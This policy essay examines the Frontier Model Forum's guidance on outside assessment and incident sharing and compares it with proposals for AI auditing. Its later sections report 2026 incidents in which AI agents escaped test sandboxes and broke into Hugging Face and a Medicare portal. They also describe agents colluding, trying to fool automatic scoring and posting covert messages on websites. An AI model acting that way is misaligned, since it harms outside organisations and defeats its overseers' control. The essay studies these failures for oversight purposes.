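- A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. It relies on standard tests such as LAB-Bench, a set of practical tasks from biology research, and suits models that are well behind the best.
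- A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views on what stops most people from causing the harm. If the obstacle is skill in the laboratory, the company tests whether the model can supply that skill.
- A threat simulation gives novices a simulated version of the key steps. Some of them have the model's help and others don't, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model adds.

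The Forum also gives sound advice on avoiding misleading results. Developers should prompt the models they compare in the same way and make sure the test questions did not leak into the training data. They should also find out whether a model scored low because it could not do the task, refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. The staff who run the tests should be separate from those who build the model, and someone should be clearly accountable for acting on the results. However, all these people work for the company. The Forum also accepts that any other method may be just as valid if it rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety. The guidance can help a careful developer, but it is too broad for anyone to use it to show that a developer had broken a rule.

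### Three jobs for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the fourth report in the series, sets out three jobs that an outsider might do. The outsider can check the developer's tests (which the Forum calls confirmation), test the model in a different way (robustness), or provide expertise that the developer lacks (supplementation).

Confirmation comes closest to an audit, and the Forum describes three methods for it. In replication testing, assessors rerun the developer's tests to see whether they get the same results. They need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum says this often exposes small but important problems, such as a model whose score changes when someone rewords a question. In a methodology review, assessors study whether a test measures what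 the developer claims, without running anything themselves. For example, they might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This can expose a badly designed test, but it can't catch mistakes made while running it.

The most ambitious method of confirmation is the holistic review, which examines the developer's whole argument, from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Reviewers look for weak inferences, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. They may need to see the company's risk analysis and its criteria for accepting a risk. A holistic review therefore covers the decision to release a model, which tests of the model alone do not. The Forum acknowledges that reviewers see how the safeguards were designed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

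For robustness, outsiders choose their own methods. In an open-ended assessment they design the tests themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum names two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, as able to do this. In adversarial testing they try to break the safeguards, for example by wearing down a model's refusals over a long conversation. The Forum acknowledges that such attacks can reveal harmful capabilities that are still accessible, because training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially. This is a useful admission from a trade body, because it gives outsiders a reason to distrust a test in which a model just refuses.

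In supplementation, outside experts act as consultants. A biosecurity expert, for example, might help a developer design a test for internal use. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise or capacity. The help may be valuable, but a company that reports it as third-party assessment could give the impression that an outsider has checked its claims.

Combining consulting with auditing has also caused problems in accounting. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm could audit work it had helped design. They want auditors to keep the two kinds of work strictly separate. The Forum says that developers may combine its three functions and that assessors who replicate tests must be independent of the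 model's development. It does not prohibit hiring one firm to design a test and later confirm the result.

### What the wording allows

The Forum writes that third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. This is true, since a visiting team with three weeks cannot do the work of a permanent safety department, though it could also sound like an attempt to keep outsiders in a secondary role. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than exists now, use nearly the same words but add that auditing does not replace external regulation either. The Forum says nothing comparable about regulation, perhaps because its report excludes assessments of regulatory compliance. The report gives no sign that the Forum sees invited testing as a step towards compulsory inspection.

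The terms of access are more restrictive. Assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and the developer should protect its training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Security specialists apply a similar rule to their own staff, so the rule is not suspicious in itself. But assessors often cannot know which document matters until they have read it, and the Forum offers them no way to challenge a developer that withholds one. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, an independent mediator would quickly settle such disputes, and auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions from a refusal that the company could not justify.

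Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, provide a way to measure how generous the Forum's terms are. They distinguish what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them and how long they have, and they combine these into three access levels:

- At AL1, evaluators can question the model and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can also use versions without safety training and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company gives them basic information about the training data and a fuller account of its safeguards.
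- At AL2, they can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The company describes its own test methods in detail.
- At AL3, they can study and alter the model's internal workings, and they receive the company's full test reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues connect these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with EU law. The code requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely, but it treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They read the code as requiring signatories to provide at least AL1, though they admit that it is open to interpretation.

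The Forum's terms can fall short of AL1. For an open-ended assessment, the Forum says a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough. It says a version with limited safety training, which AL1 includes, "may potentially be helpful". The Forum sets no minimum number of days, saying only that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. A developer could give outsiders the finished product for a few days and still claim to have followed the practice the Forum describes.

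The Forum stretches the meaning of "third party" when it writes that open-ended assessment can also involve internal assessors, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that test the model and build its safeguards. Internal auditors do find real problems, but the company employs them, sets their budget and can reassign them. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. The Forum doesn't say that internal staff can replace outside assessors in every role, and it may only be recognising that some companies have such teams. Even so, its wording would allow a member to describe its own employees' work in the terms the Forum uses for outside assessment.

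Finally, the report describes practice without prescribing it. The Forum says the report mainly covers approaches that various members have "used or considered", and that no prescribed standards exist. "Considered" could include an approach, such as replication, that a company thought about and rejected. The report sets no required test and lets the developer decide whether an assessment is appropriate at all, so no company could fail an audit against it. The report also creates no duty to publish what the assessors find.

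### The reasons for caution

The Forum gives reasons for asking so little, and some of them are good. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and people who understand both AI and biological weapons are rare. Brundage and colleagues also see a shortage, estimating that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. If every developer had to arrange a deep assessment of every model tomorrow, many of those assessments would be shallow.

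But the shortage depends partly on the companies. Testing laboratories for consumer goods multiplied when manufacturers, retailers and governments began to demand testing, and AI evaluators could multiply too if developers committed to hiring them. The Forum calls for accreditation, training and sustainable funding, all of which would help, but in its report no member promises to buy a certain number of assessments or to pay for the training.

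Deeper levels of access raise serious security concerns. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities might work out its size and parts of its design, and that a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. They think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, using temporary accounts, signing confidentiality agreements and inviting evaluators to work on site. They conclude that companies can clearly provide AL2 today. AL3 is less certain because, when they wrote, no outside evaluator had publicly tried it on a closed model.

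The lack of technical standards is the weakest excuse an industry body like the Forum could offer, since writing standards is one of its stated purposes. The Forum recognised that its three functions might correspond to established terms such as verification, validation and accreditation, and planned a further publication to match them up. That would let an accredited testing laboratory see which of its existing procedures counted as confirmation, and let a government refer to them in a contract or a law.

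The guide that the Frontier Model Forum had planned was not on its list of publications in September 2026, thirteen months later. The Forum had published six more issue briefs and another technical report in the meantime. It may have addressed some of the same topics in its comments to NIST on a draft standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, but those comments do not replace a guide of its own.

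Evaluators moved faster than the Frontier Model Forum. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator's payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Reports should name the evaluator and state any limits on access or publication. The standard shows that a group could agree on basic conditions for outside assessment only four months after the Frontier Model Forum's report appeared, though it does not settle the harder scientific problem of which test score indicates that a model is dangerous.

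### What a full audit would add

Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to financial auditing, in which auditors would examine the company as a whole as well as individual models. An accurate test of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. For example, the public version of a model may be well protected while staff use a more dangerous version internally, or the company may change a filter the week after the assessors leave.

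The proposal has 48 authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win work or influence if auditing grew, so its recommendations need the same scrutiny as the Forum's. Its most useful contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Charnock's access levels have similar initials but describe only the access a company gives its evaluators.

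| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Capabilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; safety arguments, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
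| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to look into any concern | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computer use; sites and staff at short notice, by several independently selected teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors still take most of the company's statements on trust. From AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. AAL-4 resembles the chemical weapons inspections, and Brundage and colleagues envisage using it, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without new technology. They recommend AAL-1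 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. One AAL-1 audit for each of the Forum's six members would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total, roughly the Forum's yearly income. The members could easily pay for that even though the Forum could not, so money does not explain why the Forum's guidance stops short of recommending an audit.

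The Forum's ambitions differ from those of Brundage and colleagues, but both groups want assessors with deep expertise who state the limits of their findings. A holistic review under the Forum's report would also involve much the same work as part of an AAL-2 audit. The two groups differ mainly over who controls the process. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. The Forum mentions sustainable funding as a task for the future and proposes no safeguards on who chooses or pays the assessors.

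### A model just below the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a company's framework requires extra safeguards if a model correctly answers at least 60 per cent of 200 questions about laboratory procedures that matter for biological weapons. The new model answers 114 correctly, or 57 per cent. The company records that the model is below the threshold and prepares to release it without the safeguards.

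The result is less reassuring than it looks. With only 200 questions, luck matters. If the questions are a fair sample, the 95 per cent margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and a model whose true rate was exactly 60 per cent would score 57 or less about one time in five. The company has also made a mistake. It tested the version meant for customers, which refused to answer 12 of the questions, and it counted the refusals as wrong answers. The model got 114 of the remaining 188 right:

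114 ÷ 188 ≈ 60.6 per cent

If the model would have done equally well on the 12 tasks it refused, it is over the threshold. In its advice on capability assessments, the Forum warns against confusing refusal with inability. A developer that followed this advice carefully would have caught the error, and outside assessment is for cases in which the developer does not follow it carefully.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessment, the company decides whether to bring in assessors, though the Forum encourages it to. The Forum gives a score narrowly below a dangerous threshold as an example of a result worth replicating, and suggests that models near a threshold might also benefit from independent testing. The company then chooses the method, which may determine what the assessors find. Assessors who rerun the test with the same prompts and scoring may get 57 per cent again,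 although alert ones might notice the refusals. A methodology review would catch the mistake if the company's documents explained how it scored refusals, but reviewers who saw only a summary could miss it. Assessors with their own questions and a version of the model without safety training would probably discover what the model can do, but the Forum treats providing that version as optional.

Whoever finds the error tells the company. The assessors have probably signed a confidentiality agreement, since the Forum expects them to follow one. A responsible company would correct the score and add the safeguards, but the company may instead argue that refusals are part of what makes the model safe and release the model anyway. The public would learn of the disagreement only if the company chose to disclose it or had agreed in advance to let the assessors do so.

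In an AAL-1 audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, the auditors could use several versions of the model, switch off its filters and ask it their own questions for several weeks. They would have a good chance of finding that the model was at or above the threshold. The company could correct factual errors in their draft, and the final report would record its objections where appropriate. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, with the auditors' statement that the summary was fair. At AAL-2 the auditors would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of the decision to release and check that customers were getting the model they had tested.

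The company would still decide whether to release the model, because an auditor cannot stop the release. It would also decide whether to have an audit, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required one. An audit of this kind is therefore not external inspection. But the audit would make it much harder for the directors to say later that they had not known, and customers and regulators could ask why the company had released the model.

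### Signs of adoption

It is hard to tell whether the guidance has changed what members do, because members largely shaped the guidance. They published their safety frameworks before the Forum wrote about how to implement them, and the Forum's report on outside assessment drew on approaches they were already using or considering. If a company's practices match the report, the report may have been based on them. Smaller or newer developers could still learn from the report, and the guidance may help them most.

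Outside its membership, the Forum has offered its views to NIST, though this does not mean NIST has adopted them. Brundage and colleagues count the Forum's best practices among the positive developments in a young field and cite the Forum as a source of emerging industry standards. They also find that these efforts, like those of the evaluators, lag behind the practice of established industries. Recognition from researchers who work on the same problem may help the Forum's vocabulary spread, but it does not bind anyone.

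The EU's code of practice came out in July 2025, a few weeks before the Forum's report. It requires signatories to have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. If a Forum member that signed the code now gives outsiders more time or deeper access, the code is at least as likely as the Forum to be the reason.

Meta provides a rough test of whether the Forum's guidance is enough to change behaviour, because it was on the Forum's last published list of members but had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. If the guidance were enough, Meta should have involved outsiders about as much as the other members did. Brundage and colleagues describe its engagement with external assessment as more variable than that of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they group it with Mistral and xAI, which are not on the Forum's lists. The test is rough because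 Meta had released the weights of many of its models, which outsiders could then test without permission, and because OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with evaluators before the code existed. The evidence fits better with each company following its own policy than with the Forum bringing them all to a common standard.

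## What information members share, and what the 2026 incidents showed

All the Forum's members signed its information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. The agreement requires more of members than the Forum's guidance does, because a company that takes part has to tell competitors about weaknesses in its own models. If the Forum changes what its members do, the effects should be easiest to find here. The agreement was severely tested in 2026, when several members disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken out of test environments and in some cases into other organisations' systems.

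### What the members agreed to

In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the organisation describes a year of work with its members' experts and lawyers to define what rivals could safely tell one another. They settled on three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Jailbreaks are one example, and tampering with training data is another.
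- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about the people responsible and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The threats category covers attacks on a member's model. None of the three categories explicitly covers an attack by a member's model on someone else, although a member could report such an attack as a dangerous capability or a flaw in its safeguards. The agreement is voluntary, so a member may also report nothing.

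Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at member companies of findings that other members had already made public, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse. It has since built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure for sharing material confidentially. In its public descriptions of the system, the Forum does not explain whether a member's report goes to every other member or only to some, whether the Forum's own staff read it, or how quickly it should arrive.

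Only member companies receive the information, not governments or outside researchers. That was the rule in March 2025, and *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief the Frontier Model Forum published on 12 May, still describes a pilot among the same six companies. Members may brief governments separately. Meserole (2026) said in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a congressional subcommittee, that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI.

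Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or looking for the same weakness in their own systems. One purpose is research that makes independent evaluations possible, so something learned through the channel could eventually help an outside evaluator. The published list does not include warning the public, an authority or a company outside the Forum. The agreement itself may allow more than this summary suggests, but outsiders can see only the summary.

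### A first year without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported on the agreement's first year on 16 February 2026. It said members had successfully shared information of the kinds covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. Its May brief went a little further and credited the information-sharing with concrete improvements across member firms.

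In its update, the Forum did not say how many reports members sent, how many members sent any, or how long a fix took. It also did not describe any flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether one member supplied nearly everything or all six contributed equally. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, had earlier judged the details of the agreement's implementation and use to be unclear, and the update did little to clarify them.

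The Forum is probably right that its members have exchanged useful information. Six large companies would be unlikely to let their trade body announce exchanges that never happened, and collections of jailbreaks are useful to anyone who has to defend a model against them. But the Forum has published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether the exchanges prevented serious harm.

The Forum also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels to governments where needed. In May it was still working on the first plan and exploring the second. Until governments are included, the channel can inform members without informing any regulator.

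### Catching the copiers

The best-documented use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation, which is a commercial threat as well as a safety risk. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is often far cheaper than starting from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models, but they call it adversarial when an outsider does it in breach of their terms of service.

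In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation (carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). The report relied mainly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The same unnamed people said the sharing was still limited because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed.

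There is a reasonable safety argument for this work. Meserole told the subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, so an openly released copy could help attackers of all kinds. The companies also have money at stake. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, US officials estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Members would have good reason to cooperate on this even if they cared nothing about safety, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how they behave when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

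A 2026 distillation campaign shows why a private channel can be useful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation whose earliest observed activity dated from the first week of July. A company that finds such a campaign needs time to investigate before it publishes, and meanwhile the same operators may be targeting its rivals. A confidential warning can reach those rivals before the public report does. The Responsible Care research suggested that firms share most readily when they already want the result, and distillation fits that pattern.

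### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May brief, the Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, in which everyone may give and receive. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to a designated authority, within a set time after a defined event. The law usually requires it, though a company may also report voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

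Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has left a test environment and copied files from a hospital. As incident response, its engineers stop the agent and work with the hospital to secure the server. The law may require the company to report the event to an authority by a deadline. The company may also tell other developers which safeguard failed, and learn that they have had similar trouble. A company could do any one of these well while neglecting the other two.

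In the brief, the Forum did not oppose mandatory reporting or offer its own channel as a replacement, and it warned against treating the two as interchangeable. This counts against the view that the Forum is a substitute for external inspection, at least on reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum's slides for a workshop held two days after the brief came out, states more explicitly that the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

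The Forum's advice on designing a duty to report incidents would mostly narrow the duty or slow reporting. It wants precise definitions of a reportable incident, tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm and written with input from the companies that will have to report. It would generally leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing. It wants deadlines that allow time for thorough analysis, and it does not want companies to have to report merely because they take part in a sharing forum.

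Some of this is sensible. An authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one, and companies will say less to one another if every conversation can become a legal filing. The argument about deadlines is weaker, because a law can require a short notice first and the analysis later, as the EU's code of practice does. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that have signed the code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until it is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

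The Forum also said little about victims. It listed affected parties among those involved in incident response but did not advise companies how soon to tell them. Within a few months, the timing of such notice had become one of the main complaints against a founding member.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious breach to become public began during a July test in which OpenAI measured how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that the agents downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious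 activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and published its first account on 21 July.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, largely with its own AI tools, according to TechTarget. Interos' *The Evolution of AI Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, dates Hugging Face's public announcement to 16 July. This is consistent with ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, which places the alert in the week before OpenAI's post. If the date is right, Hugging Face publicly reported an attack by an unidentified AI four days before OpenAI told it whose AI was responsible.

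Other members soon disclosed incidents too. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that Anthropic announced three past incidents the week after OpenAI's post, and that Meta reported a similar attack by one of its models a few days later. The British government's testing body, UK AISI, then disclosed that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during its own testing, so outside examiners can evidently lose control of models too. By September, Google was among the companies that had confirmed containment failures, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), which does not indicate whether Google's models reached anyone else's systems.

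The Australian case is the most troubling because of the delay in reporting it. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

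The table sets out the dates. A dash means that these accounts give no date or mention no investigation.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the company | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | About 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research; report on 26 August |
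| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June | – | After 84 days, probably in September | 23 September, by the prime minister | – |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | – | By late July | – | Late July | Anthropic prepared transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | – | September | Found while preparing those transcripts |
| Meta | – | – | – | About the start of August | – |
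| Google | – | – | – | By September | – |

Only the Hugging Face case has a full set of dates, and in that case the victim announced the breach before the developer had told it anything. These accounts do not even date the Meta and Google incidents. The Forum could have encouraged its members to disclose the same basic facts in the same form, which would have made the incidents much easier to compare, but no results of any such effort are visible.

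Slow discovery may be a bigger problem than slow disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The AI agents it used for the search missed a set of transcripts from models that had also had internet access. The fourth incident came to light in August, about seven months after it happened, because staff were collecting transcripts to show METR, an outside group. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have revealed this one any sooner.

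Outsiders found further cases at OpenAI. Its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board, and Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the company seemed to have known for months without disclosing it. Reuters then reported, based on evidence from six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases in order of severity and that this activity was closer to spam than to hacking. That distinction is fair, but the company had been deciding by itself which cases were serious enough to mention, and the websites' owners had no say.

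Companies can also detect breaches quickly. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got round its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. One case is not enough to show that OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July, because this breach may have been easier to spot.

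These are case reports in the medical sense, detailed accounts of single events published because someone noticed them. They show that such failures can happen at well-funded companies with published safety frameworks, but not how often they happen or whether Forum members have more of them than other developers. A company that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. The public cases are also a small share of the total. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, relaying a report by Axios, describes a review of tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed, although most are not known to have harmed anyone.

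### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face incident, and their report is the best evidence of what invited investigators can achieve. Two came from METR, and the third, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a visit planned for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two more days when they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August after they pointed out that the records were incomplete.

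They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore leave the agents with the same reason to break in.

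OpenAI controlled the terms of the investigation. It set the period covered, which ended on 13 July, limited direct excerpts from the models' reasoning to thirty, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter post on Redwood's site, lists what the agreement left out: how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. A regulator would probably have started with those questions.

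The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This shows how third-party assessment differs from external inspection, because even capable and apparently honest investigators had to consider whether companies would invite them back.

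A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, has, required by law if necessary. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both judgements seem right, because OpenAI gave outsiders more raw material about an embarrassing failure than companies usually do, but did so without granting them any right to it.

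The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for more, proposing inquiries into what the agents did, which training caused it and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, though METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Where the Forum was

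There is no known public record of the Forum warning an affected organisation, investigating any of these breaches or reporting one to an authority. Hugging Face's own staff, METR and Redwood, UK AISI, independent researchers and the Australian government did such work publicly. The Forum had never promised to investigate incidents. Its channel is confidential, so members could have exchanged detailed warnings within hours without leaving a trace that an outsider could find.

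There is some indirect evidence about whether they did. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in its internal systems in early July, before the attack. The Forum's scheme would probably class these as precursor events, which members share through a voluntary channel and need not report to an authority. If OpenAI had recognised the May communication as a precursor and told the other members then, Anthropic and Meta would probably have searched their own records at about that time. But their disclosures came in the two weeks or so after OpenAI's public post. The public news most likely prompted their searches, although they may have begun earlier and waited to publish.

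On 3 June, about five weeks before the attack, the Forum published a brief on the security of AI agents. As Meserole summarised it for the subcommittee, the brief's argument was that developers should let an agent do only what its task requires, and should surround it with fixed controls that contain the damage when the model misbehaves. This was good advice on nearly the right subject, but it did not prevent the failure at a founding member. Five weeks is a short time to rebuild a company's research systems, so the failure is stronger evidence that publishing advice has limits than that the brief was poor.

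In September OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use, and that it was developing a framework to share soon. The Forum had published its brief on incident reporting four months earlier. OpenAI's remark is consistent with the brief, which set out principles but left the definitions open. OpenAI had helped found the Forum to develop common standards, yet none was ready when it needed one.

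The Forum's rating scheme for jailbreaks is a work in progress, open for comment until 21 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It would not cover failures like the Hugging Face case, in which nobody had to defeat the safeguards because OpenAI had reduced them for the test. A common scale for containment failures would need to measure other things, such as how far the agents got and how long they ran before anyone noticed.

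*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends creating a common standard for security alerts about agents and an exchange through which the main model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt hostile agents. Several Forum members are both model and cloud providers. The proposal would make little sense if the Forum's channel were already known to do this job, but outsiders cannot find out whether it does. Meserole had argued in June for strengthening existing channels because building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting again. That is plausible, but it would be more persuasive if the Forum could point to a warning that had arrived in time.

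### Secrecy and trust

The case for confidentiality is strong but limited. A collection of working jailbreaks would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. An engineer will describe a mistake more frankly to five colleagues at other companies than to a journalist or a prosecutor. The Forum argues in its May brief that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. If every exchange had to be public, members would probably stop sharing.

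But because of the same secrecy, no official or customer can tell whether members send a hundred useful warnings a year or none, and members can cite the agreement as evidence of responsibility either way. INPO is secretive too, but the public does not have to rely on its word, because the NRC inspects the same plants.

In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes details that would identify people and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, and the board has legal powers to investigate them. Confidential sharing works there alongside compulsory investigation, much as the Forum's own distinction between sharing and reporting would allow. Unlike the Forum, however, aviation has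 an agency outside the industry running the confidential system.

The Forum could answer part of the objection without revealing any jailbreaks. It could publish the number of reports in each category, how many members had sent at least one, how long reports typically took to reach the other members, and how many led to a fix. It could also let a trusted outsider check these figures against the records. With only six members, even totals might hint at who had reported what, but yearly figures for each category would reveal little. In May the Forum promised further updates and lessons from the channel over the coming months, and outsiders would learn more from a few such figures than from another general assurance.

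## Who has tested the members' models from outside

More is publicly known about outside testing than about the Forum's confidential channel, because developers usually name some of their testers when they release a model. By the summer of 2026, two governments, several non-profits and a few security firms had tested members' models, and two members had tested each other's. The terms of these tests differed widely, but no tester is known to have had the power to stop a release. The Forum had a publicly known role in only one of the tests, a laboratory trial in biology.

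### Government testers

CAISI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* dates the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to 5 May 2026.

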